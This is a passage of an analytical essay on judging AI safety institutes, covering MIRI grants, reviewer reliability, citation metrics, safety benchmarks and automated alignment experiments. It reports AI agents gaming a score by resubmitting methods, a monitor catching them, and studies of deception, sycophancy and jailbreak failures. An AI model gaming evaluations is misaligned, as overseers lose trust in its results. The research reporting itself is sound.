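Suppose reviewers would be unimpressed 95 per cent of the time if the research were poor, and 80 per cent of the time if it were good. A funder who started with even odds should then think the research has a 46 per cent chance of being good after an unfavourable review. If good research left reviewers unimpressed only half the time, that chance would be 34 per cent. Nobody knows which figures fit MIRI. An institute with poor research could also have predicted that reviewers would be unimpressed, and it would have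 been right just as easily.

Open Philanthropy found no compelling alternative to the reviews except the long conversations it was already having. It noticed that Christiano, who had thought about the relevant problems longer than the other advisors, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work. He may have understood it better. But people who spend years on a problem are often those who found the approach promising to begin with, so his experience does not show that his optimism was justified.

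### Why MIRI received $500,000

Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers. After the review, it instead gave $500,000, with a strong chance of renewal the following year.

Open Philanthropy made the grant partly because it doubted its own assessment. Few people were clearly qualified to judge MIRI's work, and traditional funders were unlikely to support MIRI if Open Philanthropy had misjudged it. Open Philanthropy also expected the grant to bring more technical people into safety research, mostly without drawing them away from more useful work. It thought MIRI's unusual pessimism could produce different ideas, and that MIRI's new machine learning programme might prove better than Agent Foundations.

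Open Philanthropy also had reasons to support MIRI that had little to do with the papers. MIRI had written in depth about the alignment problem as early as 2001, when almost nobody else did, and it had helped or inspired researchers whose work Open Philanthropy valued. The advisors and officers broadly agreed that it deserved some support for this. Its senior staff had also given a lot of time to the review, and Open Philanthropy expected to ask for more.

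Open Philanthropy also believed that MIRI's undiplomatic manner had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the alignment problem, or reluctant to work on it for fear of being associated with MIRI. It worried, too, that almost nobody at MIRI had practical experience of machine learning.

Open Philanthropy thought it could have argued for giving MIRI anything from nothing to $1.5 million a year. It chose an amount meant to show that it saw substantial value in MIRI but did not fully endorse it. A donor who treated the grant as a judgment of MIRI's research would therefore have misread it.

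### One favourable review and a larger grant

In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. The yearly amount, $1.25 million, was two and a half times the previous grant, and Open Philanthropy now aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget.

The main new evidence was one machine-learning researcher's very favourable review of logical induction, a method that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them over time. No outsider had reviewed this result in 2016. The reviewer was interested in AI safety and had an outstanding reputation in machine learning, and at least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisors also rated the reviewer as outstanding. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody with comparable credentials who was as excited about MIRI's work. It had also made several more grants in the field by then, so it worried less that a large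 grant to MIRI would look like a special endorsement of MIRI's approach.

Open Philanthropy was still sceptical because of most of its advisors' opinions, but the review persuaded it that MIRI's research had a real chance of being extremely valuable. Karnofsky has described Open Philanthropy's approach as "hits-based", meaning that it accepts many failures to get a few very large successes. For such a funder, one excellent judge who sees great promise may matter more than several who see little, because averaging their opinions would hide the possibility of a large success.

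A funder who consults enough people will eventually find an enthusiast. If each of a dozen reviewers had a 10 per cent chance of overrating mediocre work, there would be a 72 per cent chance that at least one of them did. Open Philanthropy reduced this risk by requiring credentials that few people have, but did not eliminate it. A second reviewer with the same qualifications could have shown whether the enthusiasm depended on one person's taste.

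### Six years of comparing output with budgets

Open Philanthropy studied one institute in depth, while a donor writing under the name Larks published a review of most AI safety organisations every year from 2016 to 2021. He read what each organisation had produced that year and compared it with its budget, much as a financial analyst compares companies. He also worked out how long its reserves would last, to judge how urgently it needed money.

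Larks concentrated on papers because they were easier to measure than public outreach, and because he thought progress would come mainly from persuading AI researchers through good technical work. This favoured older organisations that had already published work. He accepted that bias because he thought new organisations should be funded by people who knew them well. He did not generally check the proofs in the papers. Each year he compared the organisations using his judgement rather than a formula, then published his choice in encoded form so that readers could make their own first.

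For example, in the 2018 review he compared Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, which both studied several existential risks and mainly wrote about strategy. He gave some of his money to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute because it had a much smaller budget and he was not sure that it had produced less in total.

MIRI was harder to judge that year because it had decided to keep most of its research secret by default. Larks could see why, since some findings might help people build dangerous AI. But outsiders could not distinguish an institute with secret findings from one that had discovered nothing. He had given to MIRI for many years and admired its work, yet he decided he could not give again without more disclosure. He suggested that large donors could read the secret research and vouch for it to everyone else.

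The field had attracted a good deal of weak research, and Larks thought that ordinary peer review was extremely bad at stopping it. Most people ignored such papers instead of criticising them, and he largely did the same. Several times, and only by chance, he heard people he respected argue persuasively that work he had admired was very bad. A donor who reads only public comments may therefore get too favourable a picture.

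Larks (2022) announced in August, in *Larks's Quick takes*, that he would stop writing his reviews because they took a lot of time and he had many conflicts of interest. He also thought that small donors no longer had much use for them. He reasoned that if a large funder already supported an organisation, a small gift might only lead the funder to give less. If the funder had rejected the organisation, the rejection was probably right, and if the funder had never heard of it, Larks probably could not help either. One of the two large funders he named was FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that went bankrupt about three months later.

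One reader answered that the reviews could still be valuable if they changed a large funder's mind. Larks later wrote that some donors had told him they benefited, sometimes years afterwards, but that he had never been able to tell how many people the work helped.

### Looking back at a grant programme

Reviewers can also assess research after the money has been spent. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute invited researchers to apply for grants to make AI safer and more beneficial. Open Philanthropy contributed $1.186 million, and the programme supported 37 projects. Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) examines what those projects had achieved after a year and a half, and which of them depended on its contribution.

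About eight projects had been below the funding line when Open Philanthropy decided to contribute. Judging by their first-year reports, six had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. But Open Philanthropy could not be sure that these projects had needed its money, because the Future of Life Institute might have funded some of them anyway by giving other projects less.

Dewey thought four of the programme's projects were particularly likely to help the field grow. Nine more seemed unlikely to have happened without the programme, and looked promising enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them itself. But eight grants had gone to people or organisations in the effective altruism movement, and Open Philanthropy thought these recipients were somewhat likely to have done similar work anyway. Dewey had little confidence in these judgements because he had not studied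 the projects in depth. He had also helped to run the programme, so he was partly reviewing his own work.

The Future of Life Institute counted 43 peer-reviewed papers by its grant-holders and 87 workshops they had organised or attended. Open Philanthropy used these figures only as a rough guide to how many researchers had encountered ideas about AI safety. It had become more worried that some applicants described their existing research as safety work without changing it. A reviewer who read only the resulting papers could easily miss this, since the research might be excellent. Comparing a proposal with the applicant's earlier work would be a better check.

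Open Philanthropy mostly avoided naming individual projects, so as not to damage anyone's reputation unfairly. This probably let its staff be franker, but it kept other donors from learning which researchers had done well.

### How often reviewers agree

A funder who relies on expert review assumes that other experts would reach a similar verdict. The organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, tested this in 2014 by sending about a tenth of the submitted papers, chosen at random, to two separate committees. Of 166 papers, both committees accepted 22 and both rejected 101. They disagreed about the other 43, and each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

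If the committees had accepted the same number of papers at random, they would have disagreed on 64, so their judgement removed only a third of the disagreement expected by chance. The organisers repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, and the committees disagreed on 23 per cent of them. Again, one committee would have rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran the 2014 experiment, later looked at how often other researchers had cited the papers. Among accepted papers, they found no relation between the reviewers' scores and citations. Among rejected papers that appeared elsewhere, higher scores were associated with more citations. They concluded that the reviewers could recognise poor papers but could not pick out the best ones.

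Grant reviewers may agree even less. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier and colleagues (2018) recreated the review process of the US National Institutes of Health and asked 43 reviewers to assess 25 applications for cancer research. Ratings of the same application were no more alike than ratings of different applications, so the score depended more on who reviewed an application than on the research it proposed.

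All 25 applications had eventually won funding, 16 at the first attempt and nine after revision, so the experiment could not show whether reviewers would agree that an application was hopeless. The reviewers' task resembles that of a donor who has already excluded the weak institutes and wants to rank the rest.

Adding reviewers makes a panel's average score more reliable only if individual reviewers' scores are positively correlated. If the correlation between any two reviewers' scores is 0.3, the average scores of two separate panels of four will have a correlation of about 0.63, and those of two panels of eight about 0.77.

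These results make some parts of the MIRI reviews more credible than others. In 2016 the advisors and the outsiders both found most of the work unimpressive, and two groups are less likely than one person to reach that verdict by chance. The 2017 decision was based on one reviewer's high opinion, the kind of judgement that the NeurIPS committees often failed to reproduce. But even reviewers who all agree can be wrong. If Karnofsky was right about AI researchers before 2014, most of them neglected a serious problem.

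### How public funders review research

The Research Excellence Framework is a periodic review of research at British universities, and its results help decide how about £2 billion of public money is divided each year. In 2021, expert panels scored research outputs for originality, significance and rigour (60 per cent of the result), impact for reach and significance (25 per cent), and the research environment for vitality and sustainability (15 per cent).

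University departments show impact by submitting case studies that trace a change outside academia to their research. A safety institute could write one about a law or a company's testing rules, but most such changes would be outcomes rather than impact in the sense used here. Nobody could write a case study of a catastrophe that did not happen. Case studies also favour research whose results departments can document within a few years, and because departments choose their best examples, the case studies don't show average results.

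The panels begin by scoring the same sample of work to align their standards, and a private funder could do the same. The funding bodies publish an overall profile of each department's submission and separate profiles for outputs, impact and environment. They do not publish scores for individual outputs, so outsiders cannot check how often panel members disagreed.

The British government has also reviewed a single institute, the Alan Turing Institute, the national centre for data science and AI. Most of its research is not about existential risk. In 2023, a review for its main public funder found that its governance and leadership needed to change, and the institute went on to receive £100 million over five years. In July 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, told it to concentrate on defence and national security, called for new leadership, and warned that the government might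 review its funding in 2026. The institute's chief executive announced her departure that September. Kyle's demands concerned the institute's purpose more than the quality of its papers. An institute can do original, rigorous research and still lose support if its funder changes what the research is for.

### Criteria for judging an institute's research

A reviewer can apply the following criteria to an AI safety institute. The last column gives a rough judgement of reliability, based on the reviews and experiments described above.

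| Criterion | Question | How reliably can reviewers judge it? |
|---|---|---|
| Rigour | Do the proofs, data and arguments support the conclusions? | Well, if they have the right specialism and enough time to check |
| Clarity | Could an informed critic say what would prove the claim wrong? | Fairly well |
| Originality | What did the research add to existing knowledge? | Fairly well in an established field, less well where there are few specialists |
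| Significance | How much will the result matter to later research? | Poorly among competent papers, better for weak ones |
| Relevance | By what steps would success make a catastrophe less likely? | Poorly, because the answer depends on forecasts about AI |
| Productivity | How much good work did the institute produce for its staff and budget? | Roughly, if it discloses both its research and its spending |
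| Additional effect | Would the same people have done similar work without the money? | Poorly from papers alone, better with interviews and earlier proposals |
| Organisation | Does it set goals it could miss, control its money and answer criticism? | Fairly well from records |

A funder should ask for a separate score on each criterion. A reviewer who admires the mathematics but sees no use for it may give the same overall score as one who finds the work careless but important, and the funder would need to respond differently to each review. Reviewers should also record their scores before they meet, because they may defer to the most confident person during the discussion.

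The funder can ask each reviewer to state the forecast about AI on which their relevance score depends. Open Philanthropy's advisors did this when they tied their doubts about Agent Foundations to transformative AI arriving through deep learning within 20 years. A donor who expects AI to develop differently can then accept the advisors' judgement of the mathematics but revise their judgement of its usefulness.

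## Papers, citations, benchmarks and scored research tasks

Expert reviews take weeks, and the reviewers often disagree. Counting an institute's papers and citations is much faster, and two assessors who use the same database should get the same answer. Researchers have also begun to score safety work directly, by measuring how much a new method changes an AI model's behaviour. These numbers measure an institute's outputs, and some give a little evidence about outcomes.

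### Counting papers and citations

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project at Georgetown University, counts English-language papers on AI safety and other technologies in ETO's *Research Almanac*. ETO had to write its own definition of AI safety research, because the field has no authoritative journal, no single category in the main research repositories and no agreed standard for what belongs in it. With that definition, ETO gives these figures for five of the largest producers:

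| Organisation | AI safety articles, 2019–2024 | Citations per article |
|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon University | 646 | 90.3 |
| Tsinghua University | 588 | 56.5 |
| Chinese Academy of Sciences | 494 | 50.9 |
| Massachusetts Institute of Technology | 452 | 73.5 |
| Stanford University | 445 | 71.1 |

An institute with twenty researchers could never match these totals, so an assessor would have to divide the totals by staff or budget. ETO also gives full credit for an article to every organisation with at least one author on it.

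According to ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, the average AI safety article had 28 citations, compared with 16 for AI articles in general. Semafor reported in 2024 that safety made up only 2 per cent of AI research, so the field seems to be small but well cited. American authors contributed to 58 per cent of the most-cited safety articles in ETO's earlier *The state of global AI safety research*, but to 44 per cent in *Still a drop in the bucket*. Other countries may have caught up, or ETO's data may have changed, so comparisons over time need more care.

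A citation shows that another researcher thought a paper worth mentioning, whether to build on it, criticise it or list it as background. To learn anything about outcomes, an assessor has to read some of the citing papers and see whether anyone reused the institute's test, changed an experiment because of it or abandoned an idea. Recent work also has few citations, however good it is, because other researchers have not had time to respond.

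### Influence outside the field

If nearly all of an institute's citations come from other safety researchers, its ideas may not have reached anyone else. One way to check is to look for citations from AI ethics, the field closest to AI safety. Ethics researchers mostly study harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination, but they share several topics with safety researchers, including how to explain a model's decisions.

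In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) examined who writes papers together. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used keywords and a language model to find 6,442 about safety or ethics. Among people who had written at least two of these, 83.1 per cent of collaborations were between two safety researchers or two ethics researchers.

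That figure seems to exclude collaborations with the roughly 51 per cent of these authors who had used keywords from both fields, since the published percentages fit together exactly if Roytburg and Miller left those collaborations out. It therefore probably overstates the divide between the two fields.

Roytburg and Miller also found that the best-connected 1 per cent of authors lay on 58 per cent of the shortest routes between the fields. The share was still 52.9 per cent when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, so a few prolific people connect most of the network whether or not there is a divide. Better evidence of separation is that only 16.9 per cent of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher were linked by five or fewer co-authorships, compared with 21.5 per cent under random labels.

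Researchers can read each other's work without writing papers together, so Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, examined what AI ethics and AI safety researchers wrote about each other's field. They collected 3,555 papers, half from the two main AI ethics conferences and half from safety researchers. A language model scored each paper from 1 to 4 on how seriously its authors discussed the other field, and again on how far they combined the two.

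Seventy-five per cent of the ethics papers and 60 per cent of the safety papers contained no reference to the other field. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classed 95.4 per cent of all papers as "disengaged", meaning that the papers scored low on both scales. Only 59 papers scored high on both. Ethics researchers were more than four times as likely as safety researchers to reject the other field's approach outright, though they did so in only 1.5 per cent of their papers.

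The scores behind these percentages are less certain than they look. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 of the papers themselves, they agreed with the model only moderately (0.48 and 0.38 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores, so the higher figures are not an independent check. "Disengaged" is also a harsh word for many of these papers, since someone who studies how a robot explores an unfamiliar room may have no reason to discuss discrimination in hiring.

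Even so, a safety institute with many citations may have had little influence on those working closest to it. Neither study covers the people many institutes most want to reach, such as engineers at frontier developers and government officials. To look for them, an assessor can sort an institute's citations by the citing author's field and employer.

### Objections to counting

In the San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment, drafted in 2012, editors and publishers asked funders not to judge an article or a scientist by the journal's impact factor, which is the average number of citations to its recent articles. A few highly cited articles can account for most of that average. Averages for institutes have the same problem. If an institute has one paper cited 900 times and nine that are never cited, its average is 90, the same as if all ten were cited 90 times.

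The 2015 Leiden Manifesto, by Diana Hicks and colleagues, recommends using numbers to support expert judgement rather than replace it, allowing for differences between fields, and judging an institution against its own mission. Citations are a poor measure of a mission to prevent catastrophe. If an institute finds a serious flaw in a company's safeguards and reports it privately, and the company fixes it without anyone publishing the finding, the work adds nothing to the institute's citation count, even if it was the most useful thing the institute did that year.

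Paper and citation counts also become less reliable when money depends on them. Researchers can split one result into three papers, cite their friends more than they need to, or choose fashionable topics. A handful of grant-makers fund much of AI safety, so if they rewarded citations, many institutes would have the same reason to seek more citations.

Another difficulty is that much AI safety work never reaches a journal. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh included preprints in their collection because safety researchers often publish their latest results as preprints or blog posts. Roytburg and Miller left preprints out, partly to avoid counting the same work twice. Either choice can be reasonable, but leaving preprints out favours universities over institutes that publish on their own websites. Both approaches miss research that an institute keeps secret, as MIRI did with most of its research from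 2018.

### Safety scores that rise with capability

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Its advantage over a citation count is that it tests how a model behaves. But *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) showed that scores on many safety benchmarks rise as models become more capable, even if nobody has worked on safety.

Ren and colleagues first scored the general capability of 26 chat models, using twelve benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Models that do well on one of these benchmarks tend to do well on the others, and a single common factor explained about 71 per cent of the variation. They used each model's position on that factor as its capability score. They then ranked the models by capability and by their results on each safety benchmark, and measured how closely the two rankings matched. A correlation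 of 100 per cent would mean that the rankings were identical, and a negative correlation would mean that more capable models tended to do worse on the safety benchmark.

| Benchmark | What a high score is supposed to show | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising advanced AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
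| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests despite tricks written by people | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text-based games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
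| WMDP, biosecurity part | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with one another. By that standard, QuALITY, ETHICS, TruthfulQA and MT-Bench also seem to measure capability. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined had this problem.

Two ways of scoring a model's confidence differ in how much they reward accuracy. Suppose one model is 90 per cent sure of every answer and right 90 per cent of the time, while another is 60 per cent sure and right 60 per cent of the time. Both have a calibration error of zero because their confidence matches their accuracy. The Brier score, a common alternative where lower is better, adds a penalty equal to the chance of being right times the chance of being wrong. That penalty is 0.09 for the first model and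 0.24 for the second, so the first looks better calibrated although it is only more accurate. Across chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5 per cent correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1 per cent for calibration error.

Ren and colleagues use the word "safetywashing" for presenting a gain in capability as progress on safety. It can improve a company's image or help researchers win grants, and it can happen unintentionally. If an institute's method raised a TruthfulQA score, a donor should therefore ask whether the method also made the model more capable in general, which would be a form of capability spillover.

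A high correlation suggests that developers will improve truthfulness anyway as they build stronger models, so an institute that works on it may have little counterfactual impact, even if truthfulness is important. The correlation does not show whether a particular method works when researchers apply it to one model and leave everything else unchanged. A low correlation does not show that a benchmark is good.

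Ren and colleagues worked mostly at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit institute, and some of them had helped build benchmarks on the list, including ETHICS, which did badly. The most capable models in their sample were comparable to Llama 3 70B, released in 2024, so an assessor would have to recalculate the correlations for current models. Their warning is less dated than their numbers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that in papers where safety and ethics researchers engaged with each other's field, the most common theme was whether tests of AI models support the claims people base on them.

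Researchers can avoid part of the problem by testing the same model before and after they apply a method, while also checking its general abilities. A large 2026 experiment used this design to compare AI systems with human safety researchers.

### Automated researchers and known failures

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, sycophancy, inventing facts, seeking power and obeying harmful requests disguised by a jailbreak. Five agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it on a small open model for about half an hour and saw the score. It then shared the result with the other agents and tried again.

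Each failure had three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated:

share of the gap closed = (score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

If training raised a benchmark score from 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 is perfect, it closed half the gap. The overall score was the geometric mean of the gaps closed on each benchmark, which is lower when progress is uneven. A method that closed 50 per cent of the gap on one benchmark and 2 per cent on another would score 10 per cent, compared with an ordinary average of 26 per cent. If any benchmark failed to improve, the overall score was zero. A method also failed if it clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions. This rule does not catch safetywashing, because a method that made the model more capable would pass.

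The agents made progress on all ten failures. For each failure, their leading method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark they had never seen. The methods that Chen and colleagues chose for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. When the agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to other tests. A funder who rewarded institutes for a single score could likewise expect gains on that score that do not carry over to other measures.

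In separate runs on sycophancy, the complete system closed between 23 and 29 per cent of the gap, so most of the problem remained. A monitor also caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Usually, an agent had resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. Chen and colleagues excluded these 39 attempts.

They also asked 28 human researchers for ideas. All had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on at least one of the failures. Each had up to eight hours to develop a method, and they submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Human ideas that both scored above zero and passed the check on general abilities covered only four of the seven.

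Chen and colleagues, two of whom were at Anthropic or on its fellowship programme, do not call this a direct comparison. The agents could see a score and try again, but the researchers had to submit their ideas without testing them. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 scored methods, so some of its lead was probably luck. The 28 volunteers may not represent the strongest safety researchers, who might do better with more time and resources. Chen and colleagues think the result supports a division of labour in which people define the failures and build the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and people refine what the agents find.

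The difference in cost is still large. An agent used about $4 of AI services an hour, so five agents running for 48 hours would cost about $960, excluding the computers that trained the models. One researcher working for eight hours at the study's rate of $150 an hour would cost $1,200.

Chen and colleagues then started 30 runs from the human ideas and compared them with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The results were similar, but all the agents had read the existing literature, so this does not show that they could do without human research. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of their methods built on an approach human researchers had already published. When the team removed the literature review from one run, the share of the gap closed fell from 29.4 to 20.7 per cent.

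All of those experiments used small models. In an early test on a much stronger one, an agent running Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8 and raised its score on a simulated audit to 65 per cent. The released version, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 per cent. The audit covered only the ten failures that the agent was trying to fix, so the score is weak evidence of how well aligned the model was in other ways.

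### Questions without a score

Claude Opus 4.8 did much worse when it had no number to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the main question from each of two unpublished conference papers and gave it to an agent. One paper, by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was about detecting when a model's input no longer resembles its training data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of AI services and time on specialised computers to write a paper good enough for a leading conference. An author of each original paper then reviewed the agent's version.

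Both reviewers rejected what they read. The paper on personas scored 2 out of 6 and the other scored 1, the lowest mark. The reviewers found the choice of data and experiments hard to justify, the conclusions unsupported and the writing very difficult to follow.

The agents had the technical skills the work required. They searched the literature well, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, and their first ideas resembled those of the original authors. But they gave up on these ideas after small, weak tests. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other dismissed six approaches in the first 14 hours, then spent most of the remaining 110 defending a negative result. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the humans later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both finished with more than half their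 budget for AI services unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tasks with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw most of the same failures, although this agent found better data. It used its whole budget in just over two days.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them, and they had already answered the question in their own way. No human researcher attempted the same task in six days, so the experiment does not show how well a person would have done. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. However, the reviewers' complaints were specific, and the agents' own reviewing tools had flagged many of the same problems. The team plans to test newer models, which may do better.

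### The value of human-staffed institutes

Both studies used Claude Opus 4.8 in their main experiments, so the difference in results probably has more to do with the tasks than the model. The agents succeeded where people had already defined the failure, built several ways to measure it and made each attempt quick to score, but failed where the agents themselves had to decide what would count as a good answer.

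If that pattern holds, an institute that mainly produces training methods for well-measured failures will find it harder to show counterfactual impact, because a developer might find a similar method in two days for the price of some computing. Institutes can use the same tools, though, and even a small nonprofit could afford them. Work that makes such searches possible becomes more valuable, especially identifying new failures and building tests that a model cannot pass just by being more capable.

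Many of the most worrying failures have no such tests. Chen and colleagues point out that some are too new or too rare for anyone to have built a benchmark, and that others may appear only after an AI system has worked for days, which makes every attempt slow and expensive. Their experiment could not show whether agents would make progress on these failures.

Some alignment research is also hard for people to check. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated research on such problems could contain systematic errors that neither humans nor AI agents notice. Developers would then trust an unsafe system, even if no agent had tried to sabotage the work. This gives institutes a reason to study how people can check research they could not have done themselves, but there is no benchmark for that either.

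Neither experiment involved advising a government, training new researchers or checking a company's claims from outside. A company can run automated researchers on its own models, but a regulator would still need someone independent to confirm the findings.

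## The histories of MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute

Citation counts and scored tasks cover a few years of an institute's work. MIRI has existed since 2000, and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) lasted from 2005 to 2024, so their histories can reveal slower effects. The order of events rules out some claims of influence, since an institute can't have inspired the founding of a company that already existed. A history can also trace how an idea spread, and it sometimes reveals unintended effects. But it records only what happened, so we can only infer what would have happened without the institute.

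Most of the people who have told these two histories took part in them. MIRI has written its own history. The fullest account of FHI is Sandberg's *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024). Sandberg worked at FHI from 2006, and he warns that his account is neither unbiased nor complete. The journalist Ough interviewed critics and admirers for *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, but his magazine receives money from Coefficient Giving, which was FHI's biggest donor. Insiders' admissions of failure are therefore more credible than their claims of success.

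### MIRI's changing plans

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI with Brian and Sabine Atkins to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, the opposite of its present aim. They assumed that a more intelligent system would also be more moral, but when Yudkowsky looked into the matter, he decided that this was completely wrong. Around 2003, the institute turned to making such systems safe, which it called the Friendly AI problem.

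From about 2006 to 2012, MIRI mainly built communities of people interested in existential risk and in reasoning well. It did not make mathematical research its priority until 2013. MIRI (2025), an appeal to donors, simplifies this history by describing technical research on safe AI as the institute's main focus from 2000 to about 2022. A donor who divided MIRI's technical results by 22 years of spending would be judging it partly on years when technical research was not its priority.

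According to *'Se eu estiver certo, não haverá sobreviventes'* (2026), Exame's interview with MIRI's president Nate Soares, he was one of the first people to speak of "AI alignment", in 2014. In 2015, Soares, Yudkowsky and a colleague published a paper on corrigibility with Stuart Armstrong of FHI.

MIRI's research went less well. It worked first on Agent Foundations, the programme that Open Philanthropy's reviewers examined in 2016. In 2017 it moved its main effort to a new programme with much more engineering. Soares wrote in December 2020 that the new programme had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to continue. They spent the next two years looking for a better plan and did not find one.

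MIRI's explanation is that people understand far too little about how to align a system smarter than themselves, and that nobody, including MIRI, has made much progress. It thinks most other researchers either work on side issues or assume away the hardest parts of the problem. MIRI kept most of the 2017 programme secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether the ideas were wrong, the team was unsuited to them, or the problem was too hard.

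### The turn to policy

MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* announced that public communication and policy had become its top priority, and that Malo Bourgon, previously chief operating officer, now led the organisation. MIRI had grown more pessimistic about solving alignment in time, and somewhat more hopeful that governments might agree to halt frontier AI development for a very long time.

Events in 2023 gave MIRI new hope. ChatGPT had made AI a public concern, and an article in which Yudkowsky called for a worldwide moratorium on large training runs was the most visited page on *Time* magazine's website for a week. The US Senate majority leader opened a forum there by asking attendees how likely they thought an AI catastrophe was. MIRI had not expected politicians to listen so soon, but it still thought policy work was very unlikely to succeed, and chose it because every other plan it knew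 of looked worse. If governments would not agree to a moratorium, MIRI wanted them at least to build an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical means to stop a dangerous project later.

Donors have supported the change. *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025) projected spending of about $7.1 million that year and year-end reserves of $10 million. The fundraiser, MIRI's first since 2019, brought in $3.4 million against a target of $6 million. *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports two further gifts, $2.9 million from an anonymous donor and $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, which helped roughly triple MIRI's reserves. Moskovitz's gift was twenty times what Open Philanthropy, which he also backed, granted MIRI in 2016. His gift does not overturn the reviewers' low opinion of MIRI's research, because MIRI now mostly does other work.

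As of 2026, MIRI runs a news channel about AI, has compiled Chinese officials' statements on AI governance, and promotes the book that Soares and Yudkowsky published in 2025. Soares told Exame that the United States and China should treat advanced AI chips like fissile material, with known locations and international monitoring. *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026) reports that he thinks humanity more likely than not has less than ten years left. He has stopped saving for retirement, which shows that he believes this but is not evidence that he is right.

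### Can research succeed without a slowdown?

MIRI argues for a halt because it sees no prospect that anyone will know how to align a much smarter system by the time AI matches human abilities in general. In autumn 2023, most of its researchers answered a poll on when AI would reach that level, and the median answer was nine years, or about 2032. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) gives its researchers' current view that smarter-than-human AI built this decade would be an unprecedented catastrophe. If alignment research cannot go much faster, only slower AI development can leave enough time for it.

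The argument also assumes that ordinary trial and error will stop working. Soares says today's systems are safe because they would fail if they tried to destroy humanity. Once a system could succeed, the first serious mistake might leave nobody to learn from it. He compares company safety teams to alchemists who fit extractor fans in the laboratory, which help but do not make the elixir of immortality work.

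Some people at MIRI disagreed with the change. One wrote, alongside the new strategy, that research was still MIRI's greater advantage in the medium and long term. This colleague thought experimental evidence would persuade regulators and company decision-makers more than philosophical argument would, and that they also needed safety standards, which someone had to develop. On this view, research can help slow AI development even if it hasn't solved alignment.

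A former employee who returned to full-time technical work in 2026 argued that because nobody at MIRI wants to stop AI permanently, the world will need a technical solution even if governments agree to a halt, and the halt would be wasted if no one were working on that solution. Such work has struggled to find support. In a discussion of *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (2024), one participant said that a network set up for several former MIRI researchers had applied for funding and received relatively little. A critic of the new strategy feared that MIRI would fail in politics while persuading young researchers that technical work was hopeless.

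MIRI's failure is better evidence about its own methods than about AI safety research in general. It chose its Agent Foundations agenda before modern language models existed, and Open Philanthropy's advisors already doubted the agenda's relevance in 2016. Researchers elsewhere have since reduced known failures such as sycophancy in real models, as Chen and colleagues did with automated agents. Soares would discount such results. The two sides disagree mainly about whether lessons from weaker systems will hold for stronger ones, and no existing experiment can settle that.

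### FHI's rise at Oxford

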